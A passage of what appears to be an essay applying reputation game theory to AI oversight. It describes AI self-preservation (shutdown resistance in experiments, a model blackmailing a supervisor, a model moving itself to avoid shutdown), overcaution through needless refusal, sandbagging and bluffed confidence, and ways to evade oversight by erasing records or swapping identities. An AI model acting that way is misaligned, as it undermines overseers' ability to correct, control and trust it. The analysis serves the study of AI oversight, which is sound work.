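The main example is another chain-store game, in which each competitor sees only what happened in the previous period. Without the shocks, some equilibria deter entry. In these equilibria, the shop fights at random half the time, which leaves competitors indifferent between entering and staying out. They can therefore enter more often after the shop has shared the market than after it has fought, with a difference just large enough to keep the shop willing to randomise.

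The shocks destroy this arrangement. The next competitor will see the shop's current choice but not what happened in the period before it, so the shop has no reason to let that earlier period affect its choice. It could still do so when it was indifferent between its actions, but the shocks almost always leave it with a single best action. Competitors can then no longer use what they saw in the previous period to predict what the shop will do, so they have no reason to respond to it. Because sharing goes unpunished, the shop always shares and competitors always enter.

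Bhaskar and colleagues point out that the argument fails when players move at the same time, because each can then have reason to consider the past if the other does. In the trust game, both sides move at once and overseers know the whole record. The distrustful equilibrium also survives small enough shocks, since every choice in it is strictly better than the alternative. With the survival probabilities in the table, it requires almost no memory, because each overseer needs to know only whether it is the first.

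Faingold and Sannikov (2011), in *Reputation in Continuous-Time Games*, support the Markov assumption in another way. They study a long-run player who acts continuously while others watch through random noise. Under general conditions, they find only one equilibrium, in which behaviour depends only on the long-run player's current reputation. They also find that a player known to be strategic gets no more than if everyone repeated the equilibrium of a single round, which would rule out forgiveness. But their game has no exit, and their model requires noise, whereas Luo assumes exact monitoring.

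In the lecture slides *Reputation in Markets*, Wolitzky (2024), one of Luo's doctoral advisers, calls the Markov restriction "problematic" if the aim is a well-founded choice among equilibria, but fine for a descriptive model. Luo uses it to choose among equilibria, selecting the Stackelberg value from many possible ones.

The restriction is also doubtful as a description of real overseers, who follow precedents and written rules and react to the mood of the moment. An accident at one company can lead regulators to restrict another company's system, even if they have learned nothing about that system's character. A company may keep every new model in a sandbox for its first month, whatever it believes about the model. Such a rule could also create the shared expectations that the distrustful equilibrium depends on, if everyone knows that conduct in the sandbox will be ignored once a model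 leaves it.

The restriction also rules out two kinds of discipline that many workplaces use. Because one offence already takes a system's reputation to zero, Markov overseers cannot punish a second offence more severely than the first, or put a system on probation that ends after a clean period.

If an AI system's conduct under restriction clearly affects its survival, the distrustful equilibria disappear with or without the Markov assumption, so the assumption doesn't matter much. It does matter when conduct under restriction makes no difference to survival, and evidence of how overseers actually treat past offences would then be a better guide than the assumption.

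### Noisy records and other commitment types

Luo leaves open what happens when exit is combined with noisy monitoring or with several commitment types. Both also matter for the argument about the last period of distrust, which relies on a committed system being certain to produce a clean record.

A noisy monitor will eventually flag even that system. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 5% of periods in which a trusted system complied, and overseers respond to each flag by restricting the system for one period, with the survival probabilities in the table. The value of always complying then falls from 198 to about 34, because nearly every false alarm leads to permanent shutdown. The noisy version of the 1989 theorem limits the total error in overseers' forecasts, but that limit offers little protection when a single restricted period usually ends the game.

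Additional commitment types could help or hurt. Suppose overseers initially assign a 10% probability to a system that always complies, 10% to one that always exploits, and 80% to the strategic type. In the distrustful equilibrium, a system that exploits in the first period then has an 11% chance of being the type that always exploits. Overseers can expect at most 89% compliance from it, which is too little for trust, so they restrict it again. Exploiting in the first period is now worth at most about 0.03, compared with 1.98 for complying, so the distrustful equilibrium no longer holds.

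A type that exploits under restriction but complies when trusted would have the opposite effect. A model might cut corners in a sandbox because it treats nothing there as real, yet behave well in actual use. If overseers think this is likely enough, they have reason to forgive misconduct in the sandbox. A strategic system can then exploit there without damaging its prospects, which is what the distrustful equilibrium requires.

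## When overseers stop using the system and so stop learning about it

Overseers can also stop learning about a system without shutting it down, by keeping it available but giving it no work. They could start using it again at any time, but an unused system produces no new evidence, so they may never find a reason to.

The limit of 43 restricted periods for a system with an initial reputation of 1% holds only if later overseers see what the system did under restriction. If they see nothing, its reputation stays at 1% and the restriction can last forever. If they see its conduct in a random tenth of restricted periods, the limit rises tenfold, to about 430 on average.

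### A bad record that nobody checks

A lack of evidence can also remove the system's reason to behave well. The trust game's payoffs exactly fit the model in Levine's *The Reputation Trap* (2021). Each overseer sees only a report on the previous period. If the previous overseer trusted the system, the report shows what the system did. If not, the report shows what the system did with probability π and is otherwise blank. The system stays in place for another period with probability δ. Otherwise a successor, usually of the same type, takes over without the overseers noticing. Besides the strategic type, one type always complies and another always exploits.

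Suppose overseers currently restrict a strategic system. Complying costs it 1 today. If the next overseer sees that it complied, overseers trust it from then on, and steady compliance brings it 2 per period instead of the 1 it gets by exploiting under restriction. That gain of 1 per period is worth 1/(1 − δ) in total, so complying pays only if

δπ / (1 − δ) > 1, or π > (1 − δ) / δ.

For a restricted system to comply, overseers would have to see its conduct more than 11% of the time at δ = 0.9, but only just over 1% of the time at δ = 0.99. The next overseer is certain to see what an already trusted system does, so that system complies whenever δ is above 1/2.

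If δ is 0.9 and π is 10%, a trusted strategic system therefore complies and a restricted one exploits, even though they have the same motives. The overseers judge both correctly. They also restrict a system when its report is blank, because a blank report means that the previous overseer restricted it. Earlier models had traps like this alongside other equilibria, but Levine proves that if types change rarely enough, the trap is the only equilibrium for an intermediate range of patience. These numbers fall just inside that range.

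A new AI system released under an old name could inherit its predecessor's bad record in this way and then have no incentive to improve it. In Levine's model, this situation lasts until a system that always complies replaces it and an overseer happens to notice.

For AI systems, I think this trap is easier to escape than it is in the model. At δ = 0.9, sandbox checks in one restricted period out of eight would be enough to make compliance the system's better choice. Levine also points out that the trap disappears if the long-run player learns whether it is trusted before it acts. An AI agent can usually see what permissions it has, so overseers who understood its incentives could trust it and expect it to comply. A developer could also publicly announce a fresh start on an agreed date, an option Levine rules out as implausible.

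### The mechanic who avoids needed repairs

In the trap, a system with a bad reputation deserves it. In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) found a case where an honest player's wish to look good destroys all of the relationship's value.

Their long-run player is a car mechanic, and a new customer arrives each period. Every car needs either a new engine or a tune-up, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. The right repair is worth u to the customer and the wrong one costs w, where w is larger than u. A good mechanic has the same payoffs as the customer, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Later customers see which repairs the mechanic made, but not which ones the cars needed.

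With u = 1 and w = 2, the possible policies have these average payoffs for the customer and for a good mechanic alike:

| Mechanic's policy | Payoff per car | Share of engine replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Always the right repair | 1 | 50% |
| Always a new engine | −0.5 | 100% |
| Always a tune-up | −0.5 | 0% |
| Always the wrong repair | −2 | 50% |

If a customer stays away, both the customer and the mechanic get a payoff of 0. If everyone knows that the mechanic is good, honest repairs and steady business are an equilibrium no matter how patient the mechanic is.

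Now suppose customers initially think there is a 1% chance that the mechanic is bad, and they expect a good mechanic to be honest. One tune-up proves that the mechanic is good, because a bad one never does tune-ups. Each engine replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. Customers will hire the mechanic as long as the probability of a bad one is at most two-thirds. That probability is 56% after seven engine replacements with no tune-up and 72% after eight, so an eighth replacement would end the business. The chance that an honest mechanic's first eight cars all need new engines is only 1 in 256.

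That remote possibility is enough to ruin the mechanic. Suppose the first seven cars all needed engines and the eighth does too. Replacing its engine earns the mechanic 1 today and nothing afterwards, an average of 1 − δ. A useless tune-up costs 2 today but proves that the mechanic is good, which brings 1 per period from then on:

(1 − δ) × (−2) + δ × 1 = 3δ − 2.

The tune-up is better if δ is above 3/4. A patient good mechanic would therefore give the eighth car a tune-up whatever it needed.

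The eighth customer can predict that a bad mechanic will replace the engine and a good one will do a tune-up, whatever the car needs. Either policy is worth −0.5 to the customer, who therefore stays away. This means that seven engine replacements in a row are already enough to end the business, so a good mechanic who has replaced six has the same reason to avoid a seventh. The seventh customer then stays away too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier customer, back to the first, who refuses to hire a mechanic who is 99% likely to be good.

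Wolitzky's proof also covers mechanics who randomise. It starts from the highest probability of a bad mechanic at which customers ever hire. With these payoffs, hiring is worthwhile only if a good mechanic makes the right repair at least a third of the time in each state. An engine replacement then raises the odds that the mechanic is bad by at least 20%. When the probability is already close enough to the limit, one more replacement would take it past the limit and end all future business. A patient good mechanic would therefore refuse to replace the engine even when it was needed. Customers would then not hire at that point, which contradicts the assumption that they do.

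This version assumes that customers always hire a mechanic who has proved to be good. Without that assumption, customers may sometimes hire the mechanic, but a good mechanic's average payoff still falls to zero as δ approaches 1. If a tune-up brought much more business, the mechanic would be tempted to do one needlessly. Customers could remove the temptation by giving little business to a proven good mechanic, but then the mechanic would earn little.

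The 1989 theorem doesn't help the mechanic because its counting argument requires a player to be seen behaving well, and once customers stay away, the mechanic can't do the honest repairs that would change their minds. Limiting customers' memory doesn't solve the problem either. According to *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory*, if customers see only recent periods but still see many of them, each refusal to hire leads to further refusals. If they see very few periods, the market survives, but only because they never learn enough to change their decisions.

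### Which games have this problem

*When is reputation bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) extends the result to a class of games. In these games, the short-run players can stay away, and when they do, no one sees what the long-run player would have done. They take part only if a "friendly" action, such as honest repair, is likely enough. Friendly actions sometimes produce bad signals, which are outcomes that a bad type produces more often, such as engine replacements in the mechanic's case. The long-run player also has an action that makes bad signals rarer and every other signal more likely. The paper calls this action a temptation, although it may lower the player's payoff today, as a needless tune-up does.

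Suppose also that types committed to friendly actions are improbable enough, and that no outcome is worse for the long-run player than being left unused. Then a very patient long-run player gets almost no more than it would if it were left unused.

Exact monitoring prevents this, because good conduct cannot produce a bad signal when overseers who use a system see exactly how it chose its actions. In the mechanic's case, customers would have to see the diagnosis as well as the repair. Ely and colleagues show that the problem persists if customers instead learn later whether the car worked and that information is even slightly unreliable. When monitoring is nearly exact, though, their theorem barely limits the payoff of a player with a given δ.

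Even a good result can be the bad signal. In another of their examples, a teacher can teach well or badly and can run student evaluations honestly or manipulate them. Manipulation guarantees a good evaluation. If students suspect that the teacher might be someone who teaches badly and manipulates the evaluations, a good evaluation counts against the teacher, who may then teach badly to look honest. Students foresee this and don't take the class. An AI system whose overseers treat very high test scores as a sign of cheating would have a similar reason to score lower than it could.

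The condition that nothing is worse than being left unused matters because a worse threat can keep the long-run player honest. Ely and colleagues give an example where short-run players can stay away in two ways, one of which lowers the long-run player's payoff by 2 per period while the other leaves it unchanged. The tempting action sometimes produces a distinctive third signal, and short-run players respond with the exit that lowers its payoff. Permanent shutdown could likewise keep an AI system honest if the system would rather be idle than shut down, and if overseers had some independent sign of needless caution.

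### How likely the honest type has to be

Suppose customers also think the mechanic might be a Stackelberg type who always makes the right repair, whatever this does to business. If that probability is above

(w − u) / (w + u),

which is one-third when u = 1 and w = 2, customers gain from hiring even if everyone else does the same repair on every car. A good mechanic can then afford one needless tune-up to rule out being the bad type, and work honestly afterwards. At δ = 0.99, this guarantees an average payoff of about 0.985. The honest type helps because it keeps customers coming at the point where the mechanic most needs a chance to clear the record.

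At lower probabilities, the honest type may not help at all. Applied to these payoffs, Ely and colleagues' sufficient condition for a bad reputation is that the honest type's probability is at most

(1/6) × (probability of the bad type)^0.72.

If the bad type has a probability of 1%, the market collapses for a patient mechanic whenever the honest type's probability is 0.6% or less. If the bad type's probability is one in a million, the market collapses even when the honest type is almost eight times as likely, and at one in a billion, it collapses even when the honest type is 54 times as likely. In the 1989 theorem, any positive probability of the type that always behaves well is enough, but here a small probability of the honest type can fail to prevent collapse even when it is many times that of the bad type.

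The required probability also rises with the stakes. Suppose a wrong repair loses the customer nine times as much as a right one gains, the same ratio as for misplaced trust in the trust game. The honest type must then be more than 80% likely before customers would hire no matter what a good mechanic does.

### Overseers who can afford to find out

Ely and Välimäki also show that the loss can be avoided when all parties have long-run objectives. For example, suppose one customer with many cars commits to bringing the mechanic twenty of them whatever happens, and to coming back after that only if at least one got a tune-up. A good mechanic then has no reason to make a wrong repair until the twentieth car, and even then only if the first nineteen all needed engines, which has a chance of about one in 524,000. A bad mechanic would cost the customer 10 over the trial, but if the probability of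 getting one is 1%, the expected loss is only 0.1, compared with an expected gain of nearly 20 from a good one.

The commitment matters because the customer might otherwise give up after the eighth engine. In *Bad Reputation in Relational Contracting*, Deb, Pai and Mitchell study a principal who chooses between a safe option and a risky one controlled by an agent. The agent wants the principal to keep choosing the risky option for as long as possible. They find that the agent's reputational incentives can be "exceedingly strong" unless both sides coordinate on the most inefficient strategies.

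A developer is better placed than a single customer to run a fixed-length trial, because it can use what it learns in every later deployment. A business that needs an agent for one job has no reason to run a trial for the benefit of others.

### Legitimate work that looks suspicious

The closest parallel to the mechanic is an AI agent that sometimes has to do what a misaligned agent would do routinely. For example, a maintenance agent may have to switch off a safeguard to repair certain faults. A misaligned agent would switch it off every time. Overseers can see from the logs whether the safeguard was off, but not whether the repair required switching it off.

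An agent that does good work but also wants to keep being used might then leave the safeguard on and let the repair fail, or refuse the job. Overseers who expected this would stop giving it such repairs, even if they thought it was almost certainly well-meaning. An agent that made the right repair without regard to its record would be more useful to them. So in this setting, concern for its reputation can make a system less trustworthy with difficult work.

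Escalation, which means passing the decision to a human, does less damage than refusal if the human can tell what the task requires. It may even solve the problem. Ely and colleagues consider a mechanic who can also give customers money. If the gift is large enough to make hiring him worthwhile whatever the repair, he can use it to prove that he is not the bad type, and the bad-reputation result no longer holds. Escalation could serve the same purpose if reviews take so little effort that overseers still gain from an agent that escalates everything. The agent could escalate while overseers doubt it and use its own judgement later. This assumes that a misaligned agent would not also escalate at first to win their trust.

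A system that only gives advice can have the same problem. In a 2001 model by Stephen Morris that Wolitzky describes, an adviser either shares the decision-maker's goals or always wants the same action. The adviser gives advice twice, and both kinds of adviser care much more about the second time. The first time, each would give whatever advice improved its reputation. In the only equilibrium, both kinds therefore give the same advice whatever the facts, and the decision-maker learns nothing from it. An AI system that avoided a justified recommendation because it sounded suspicious would withhold information in the same way.

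I don't expect most AI systems to end up like the mechanic. Developers can often inspect an agent's reasoning or rerun the task to see whether a step was necessary, and they may already think it quite likely that the system is honest. The danger is greater in work such as security research, where legitimate and harmful steps look alike and a mistake could do serious damage.

### What people did in the laboratory

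*Is Reputation Good or Bad?* (Grosskopf and Sarin, 2010) tested the theory by varying whether short-run players could see a long-run player's past choices. In its game, which closely resembled the mechanic's, reputation could help or harm the long-run player. Reputation was seldom harmful, and its benefits were weaker than the theory predicts. When concern for their reputation conflicted with concern for the other player, long-run players usually acted out of concern for the other player.

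Soraperra, Suvorov and colleagues (2019) did find harm in a later experiment, *Doing Bad to Look Good*. They assigned 176 students to be buyers or sellers of hypothetical repairs. A buyer needed a major repair with probability 1/6 and otherwise a minor one, and only the seller knew which. Sellers earned 7 points for a major repair and 6 for a minor one. Buyers got 10 points for the right repair and 5 for the wrong one. A seller who made a minor repair when the buyer needed a major one therefore lowered both payoffs.

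The researchers varied whether buyers knew who the seller was and what they could do afterwards. The last column combines the two rates using the probability of each repair.

| What buyers could do | Sellers making a needed minor repair | Sellers making a minor repair when a major one was needed | Right repair overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; seller anonymous | 37% | 5% | 47% |
| Nothing; seller identified | 49% | 4% | 57% |
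| Rate the seller, whose record was later announced | 70% | 10% | 73% |
| Share 15 points with the seller | 83% | 34% | 80% |

Harmful minor repairs became common only when a good image could earn money. On average, buyers gave sellers 1.92 fewer points after a major repair, so making one could cost a seller more than the extra point it earned. The sellers most like the good mechanic, those who always made the right repair when anonymous, made a harmful minor repair 25% of the time in the treatment with rewards.

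Even so, buyers got the right repair far more often when they could reward sellers, because the rewards also discouraged needless major repairs. That gain would shrink if major repairs were needed more often. Soraperra and colleagues did not let buyers refuse a repair, so their experiment shows the temptation but does not test whether the market collapses. They suggest their design made it easier than Grosskopf and Sarin's for participants to see that bad behaviour could build a good image.

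Other experiments found related distortions in expert work. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, people who wanted to seem well informed often misreported what they knew, even where honest reporting could have been an equilibrium. Erlei (2024) found that high-ability experts were less likely to invest in an algorithmic decision aid when they could build a reputation.

### Telling a motive from a habit

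All these participants could understand how a good record would benefit them. An AI model that refuses harmless requests may not be trying to protect its record. If its training penalised harmful help more heavily than needless refusal, it may have learned to refuse anything that resembles a harmful request, whether or not anyone will remember its response. A measured rate of over-refusal could result from either this training or a concern for its record.

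Experimenters could distinguish a reputational motive from a fixed habit by copying the laboratory designs. They would give a model the same legitimate but suspicious-looking tasks and vary only whether later overseers would see its choices, or whether those choices would affect its future use. If the model refuses tasks to protect its reputation, it should refuse fewer of them when its record has no consequences, whereas a fixed habit should produce no change. peralice's experiment on cheating used a similar method, adding one line to the prompt. The comparison would be hard to interpret if the model did not believe the prompt's claims about its record.

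If the model refuses legitimate work out of habit, developers can correct this by training it on more examples of legitimate work that looks suspicious. If the model is protecting its record, they also need to change what counts as a good record, for instance by penalizing needless refusals and checking whether flagged actions were justified.

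## Whether a deployed model is the kind of player the theorems describe

The theorems assume a strategic player. A model that refuses suspicious-looking work purely out of habit is not one, because possible later gains don't affect what it does. The theorems also assume that the same player is present in every period, that it cares about later periods, and that overseers think there is some chance it is a type that behaves well whatever the incentives. These assumptions are fairly natural for a shop or a government, but each is open to dispute for a language model.

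### One lasting player with a fixed type

The agent a customer deals with usually combines a trained model with a system prompt, tools, stored memories and the software that coordinates them. Its operator can change any of these and keep the agent's name. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) concludes that reputation therefore has nothing stable to attach to. It compares giving such an agent a reputation to giving a credit score to a person with dissociative identity disorder, whose conduct may depend on which personality is present.

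Hu and colleagues list eight conditions for reputation to work. The rated party must persist, behave consistently and meet others repeatedly. Both sides must remember, others must be able to see the conduct, sanctions must hurt the rated party, a new identity must be hard to obtain, and onlookers must learn from seeing others punished. They argue that language-model agents meet none of these conditions, which leaves operators several ways to cheat. An operator can swap the model behind a trusted name, drop a damaged name and start again, or copy a trusted model and run an altered version that benefits from its reputation. An agent could also build up a record within hours through many small jobs, then exploit a single large one.

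Such changes undermine the counting argument behind the 1989 theorem, which assumes that a system's type never changes. Suppose a long record has made overseers certain that a system is the commitment type. Its operator then starts updating it, and each update has a 10% chance of producing a new type, which has a 10% chance of being committed. The overseers' confidence that the system is committed should fall to 91% after one update and 83% after two. If they expect a strategic type to exploit their trust, they need at least 90% confidence to leave the system unrestricted, so they should restrict it after the second update, even though its record is still clean.

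However, the theorem requires less than Hu and colleagues ask for. A sanction has to affect the system's conduct, but it doesn't have to make the system suffer. Overseers have to remember the record, but the system only has to know what today's conduct will lead to, and that information could be in its prompt. Hu and colleagues object that a model with frozen weights cannot learn from punishment once training ends. But frozen weights are also the closest thing a model has to a fixed type. If a thousand copies run with the same weights, prompt and tools, they share a type, so overseers can pool their records and learn about that type much faster than they could learn about a single human worker.

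Running a model as many copies weakens the incentive to behave well if each copy cares only about its own session. Permanent restriction after a first offence then deters exploitation only if the chance of another task in the same session is at least 1/2, which means an average of at least two tasks per session. Most sessions probably meet that condition. But if overseers read the logs only after a session ends, the restriction comes too late to affect the copy that misbehaved, however long the session was.

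Hu and colleagues propose tying an agent's identity cryptographically to its exact configuration, so that any change triggers a new evaluation and resets its reputation. This would restore the fixed type, but a system that its operator updates every week would lose its reputation every week. They leave open how large a change must be to count.

Another reply is that the developer is the long-run player. Customers judge a developer's record of releases, and the commitment type is a developer that releases only well-behaved models. Hu and colleagues accept that this works for today's online services, where someone identifiable can bear the consequences. They expect it to work less well as agents delegate to other agents, and not at all for agents that run without an owner. The reply also doesn't help when the developer is the overseer, because a developer can't use its own reputation to judge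 whether to trust its newest model.

A developer in that position can still learn from earlier models in the same family, to the extent that it trained them in the same way. But closely related models can behave differently. In peralice's experiment, the line about a benchmark changed how often Claude Fable 5.2 cheated but barely affected how often Fable 5.1 did.

### Records that a system can abandon or erase

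In the trust game, exploiting always brings the system an extra 1, however much overseers trust it. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) studies a market where the gain grows with trust. A higher reputation score and a deeper track record both bring the agent more business. If it stays honest, it earns a fee f on each unit of business. It can instead steal a share θ of everything customers currently entrust to it, pay to re-enter the market, and start again with an almost blank record.

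One might expect a better reputation to make theft less attractive, because the agent has more to lose. But it also has more to steal. Gatta and colleagues show that when reputations change slowly and the agent posts no deposit, temptation rises with reputation if

θ(1 − δ) > f,

and falls if the inequality is clearly reversed. The reason is that a unit of business is worth θ to a thief today and f/(1 − δ) to an agent that serves it honestly for ever.

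In their numerical example, θ is 0.7, f is 0.06 and re-entry costs 0.05. At δ = 0.9, honest service is worth 0.6 per unit, while stealing is worth 0.7. In the limiting case where reputations hardly move, their formula implies that the agent stays honest while its business is below about 45% of the maximum and steals once it has more. At δ = 0.95, honest service is worth 1.2 per unit and the agent never steals. If an overseer gives a system more freedom as its record grows, an insufficiently patient system could therefore reach the point where it gains more by exploiting that freedom than by staying honest.

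A deposit that the agent forfeits if it steals can prevent this. At δ = 0.9, a deposit equal to a tenth of the agent's business would be enough in the limiting case, if locking up the money costs 3% of its value per period. But larger deposits reduce the effort an honest agent puts into its work. AI systems seldom own anything, so the operator would normally have to provide the deposit.

Gatta and colleagues also compare an agent that must start again under a new name with one that keeps its name and the depth of its record but has a lower score. Having to start again generally deters theft better, because the agent keeps less of its old reputation. Easy renaming is therefore most harmful where newcomers win business quickly. By the same logic, a vendor whose customers mostly stay after a serious incident has less reason to prevent the next one.

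Deleting evidence of past conduct may be easier than abandoning a name. In *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei 2023), an opportunistic firm can pay a small cost after each period to erase the record of what it just did. Consumers see the remaining record, but not how many entries are missing or how old the firm is. An honest firm always supplies high quality and never erases anything.

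Pei proves that if firms live long enough and erasing records costs less than supplying high quality, an opportunistic firm gets close to the lowest payoff that consumers can hold it to. With suitable numbers, each of the firm's payoffs in Pei's main example is 1 less than the AI system's corresponding payoff in the trust game. A system that could easily erase its record would therefore get about 1, the same as under permanent distrust. This holds even if overseers initially think the system is very likely honest.

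When a firm can erase evidence of cheating, consumers can learn only from the length of its clean record. They expect an honest firm to have a long record, so they distrust short ones, and the longer firms live, the longer a record must be to earn trust. But an opportunistic firm can easily keep its current standing by erasing bad entries, so it supplies high quality only if trust grows quickly with each new entry. These two requirements conflict when the firm is long-lived. In equilibrium, the opportunistic firm must sometimes give up and let consumers see that it cheats, which makes sense only if pursuing a reputation was worth almost nothing to it.

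A longer expected life makes trust more valuable in Luo's model, but in Pei's it makes a short clean record more suspicious. Overseers can avoid this problem by keeping a log the agent cannot alter, or by counting tasks. If an agent has completed 1,000 tasks and the log has 990 entries, they can treat the ten missing entries as offences, so the agent gains nothing by erasing them. Customers who rely on a developer's own account of past incidents have less protection, because they rarely know how many incidents there were.

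### Whether models value staying in operation

The threat of shutdown gives no incentive to a system that doesn't care whether it continues. In case A of Luo's model, a trusted system has a 1% chance of shutdown if it complies and a 30% chance if it exploits. If the system counts only the current period, complying is worth 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 and exploiting is worth 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, so it exploits.

But the model doesn't have to value the future very much. Suppose it values each period at a fixed fraction of the one before, on top of discounting for the risk of shutdown. If overseers don't forgive an offence, compliance becomes its better choice once that fraction reaches about 7% under trust, or about 24% under restriction.

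Experiments have not settled whether models care even this much. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reviews a large experiment by Schlatter and colleagues. The experimenters gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

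Much of this resistance disappeared when the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown. The rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the researchers told it that shutdown had priority over everything else.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* traces similar behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro to a misguided attempt to finish the task, and reports that the behaviour disappeared once the prompt clearly gave shutdown priority. According to Thorstad, the resistance also disappeared when the researchers told models that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A model trying to survive should have resisted more strongly in that case.

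Not everyone accepts that unclear instructions explain the results. In the discussion of *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, one commenter suggests that models recognise that avoiding shutdown would serve many goals, but that this reasoning doesn't sway them enough to override an explicit order. On this view, researchers should measure how strongly the reasoning influences models, since more training on long tasks could strengthen its effect. Another participant replies that a model trying to complete the one task in front of it is enough to explain the results.

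If that reply is right, overseers can do little to influence these models by threatening shutdown. A model whose only goal is to finish its current task has a reason to avoid interruption, but no reason to avoid a shutdown after the task is done, which is when most overseers would act on what they found in the logs.

More recent behaviour is just as hard to interpret. 凤凰网's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model, working as a research assistant, read in a workplace chat that a system update would shut down its instance. It considered setting up an outside job to restart itself but dropped the idea. It saved handover notes, warned a researcher and asked for a missing access key, then used the key to move itself to the new setup. Either a conscientious assistant or a system that valued its own survival might have done this. An OpenAI safety researcher said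 that the behaviour was not misalignment, but that preparing for shutdown could make other misaligned behaviour more serious.

Even a model that values survival may behave worse when threatened with shutdown. In the test of Claude 4 that Thorstad describes, fictional emails revealed that a supervisor planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) finds that prompts that strengthen a model's concern for self-preservation, such as by stressing its value to society, can lead it to take harmful risks. In case A, the possibility of shutdown encourages good conduct because exploiting lowers the chance of survival, but the same concern for survival gives a model reason to blackmail if blackmail raises that chance.

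The threat of shutdown also has to be credible. Researchers at Stuttgart and Oxford assigned AI agents to supervise another system and switch it off if necessary. The agents tried to prevent the shutdown in 38.3% of cases, according to AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026), a Russian-language report that cites the German newspaper Bild. This suggests that overseers should check that AI systems will carry out a shutdown before relying on them to do it. The result doesn't show whether the agents valued their own survival.

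Developers can influence how much a model cares about being shut down. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained to argue against shutdown by pointing to lost context and unfinished work. An AI auditor then tested them in 36 new scenarios, and a separate judge scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for self-preservation. In a conversation that scored 8, the model clearly argued for its continued operation but neither refused shutdown nor deceived anyone.

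*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) takes another approach. It puts models in the role of a deployed system and asks whether the system's owner should replace it, given the performance figures. Some prompts ask whether to go ahead with the replacement and others whether to cancel it, which helps to separate a real preference from a habit of saying yes. A model's recommendation could still differ from what it would do to survive.

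What the model regards as its own survival also matters. Hu and colleagues cite experiments by Douglas and colleagues in which changing what an agent identified with, such as a single instance or the model's weights, altered its behaviour as much as changing its goals. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) sets out a direct test, which trains models to identify with one attribute of their deployment, such as the running instance, then checks whether they reject a maintainer's plan to end that attribute while everything else stays the same. A model that identified with its weights would lose little when a session ended, so ending sessions would not deter it.

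Overseers might want a system that cares about shutdown enough to behave well but not enough to resist it. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proves theorems suggesting that this is hard to achieve. Agents that meet some apparently harmless conditions will often try to stop a shutdown button from being pressed, or to get it pressed, even when they must give up something else they value to do so. Roughly, an agent that expects to do better by continuing has a reason to protect itself. Thorstad replies that an agent may also have goals, such as respecting people's wishes, that could outweigh self-preservation.

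Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, defends the opposite design, a system whose goal is to be shut down. Such a system might manipulate people into shutting it down, though Goldstein argues that this problem is not so serious. Reputation would work worst on this kind of system because it would treat permanent shutdown as a reward. Overseers who shut systems down for exploiting would give it another reason to exploit.

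### Whether models respond to incentives

A system may care about the future and still misjudge how its conduct will affect it. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an AI agent that reports how confident it is about a task and a user who decides whether to delegate the task or do it herself. The agent earns a fee only if she delegates, and otherwise she doesn't learn whether it would have succeeded. She is unsure how able the agent is, and whether it is an honest type that always reports truthfully or a strategic type that wants fees.

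Honest reporting by the strategic type cannot be an equilibrium in the two-period game. If the user expected honest reports, she would attribute any failure after a confident report to bad luck. The agent would then bluff, because it would face no penalty for doing so.

Arghal and colleagues put a language model in the agent's position and told it the true chance of success for each task. They varied the user's beliefs and the weight on the current fee across 100 situations. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of tasks it would probably fail and 98% of tasks it would probably complete. It bluffed at least half the time in 75 of the 100 situations.

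The model's choices were consistent with its expectations. When it estimated different payoffs for the two reports, it chose the report with the higher estimate 95% of the time. But its expectations were too pessimistic. It estimated a 68% chance that the user would delegate after a confident report, in situations where she was certain to. Where its reputation could survive a failure, it still expected to earn less than half of the next fee. In situations where the only equilibrium was to bluff every time, it bluffed 72% of the time.

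Here, the mistake made the model somewhat more honest, but in the trust game it could have the opposite effect. In case C, where shutdown is likely whatever the system does, a restricted system gets 0.40 by complying and 0.25 by exploiting. If the system estimated only a 44% chance of earning trust by complying, and otherwise expected permanent restriction, it would value compliance at 0.22, so it would exploit. In case A, it would still comply, because it would value compliance at 79 and exploiting at 1.

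The same incentives also distorted the model's confidence on real maths questions. The gap between its average confidence and its accuracy grew from 10 percentage points to 19. Its average confidence had been 29 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but this difference fell to 14 points. The researchers estimate that bluffing like that in the first experiment would make a user who trusted the agent's reports lose 68% of the potential gains from delegation. Most of that loss comes from information missing from the reports, so even a user who knew how the agent bluffed could not recover it.

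Other results suggest that models respond too little to incentives. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o play standard economic games, including a prisoner's dilemma and an investment game. Without further training, it cooperated more than a self-interested player would and adjusted little when the payoffs changed.

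In a pricing game between two firms, GPT-4o charged nearly monopoly prices when the prompt hinted at collusion, but only slightly more than competitive prices when the prompt stressed competition. Fine-tuning on a small set of examples made the model more consistently self-interested or more consistently moral, depending on the examples. Both fine-tuned versions changed their prices less between prompts.

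GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its weak response to payoffs is weak evidence about the best current models. The two studies also gave their models different roles, and Arghal and colleagues' agent had to maximise fees. Still, the studies suggest that a model's strategic behaviour depends on its training and its role. The same model could act like the commitment type as a general assistant and like the strategic type when an operator puts it in charge of sales. Overseers would then need a separate record for each role.

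### When a system expects to escape oversight

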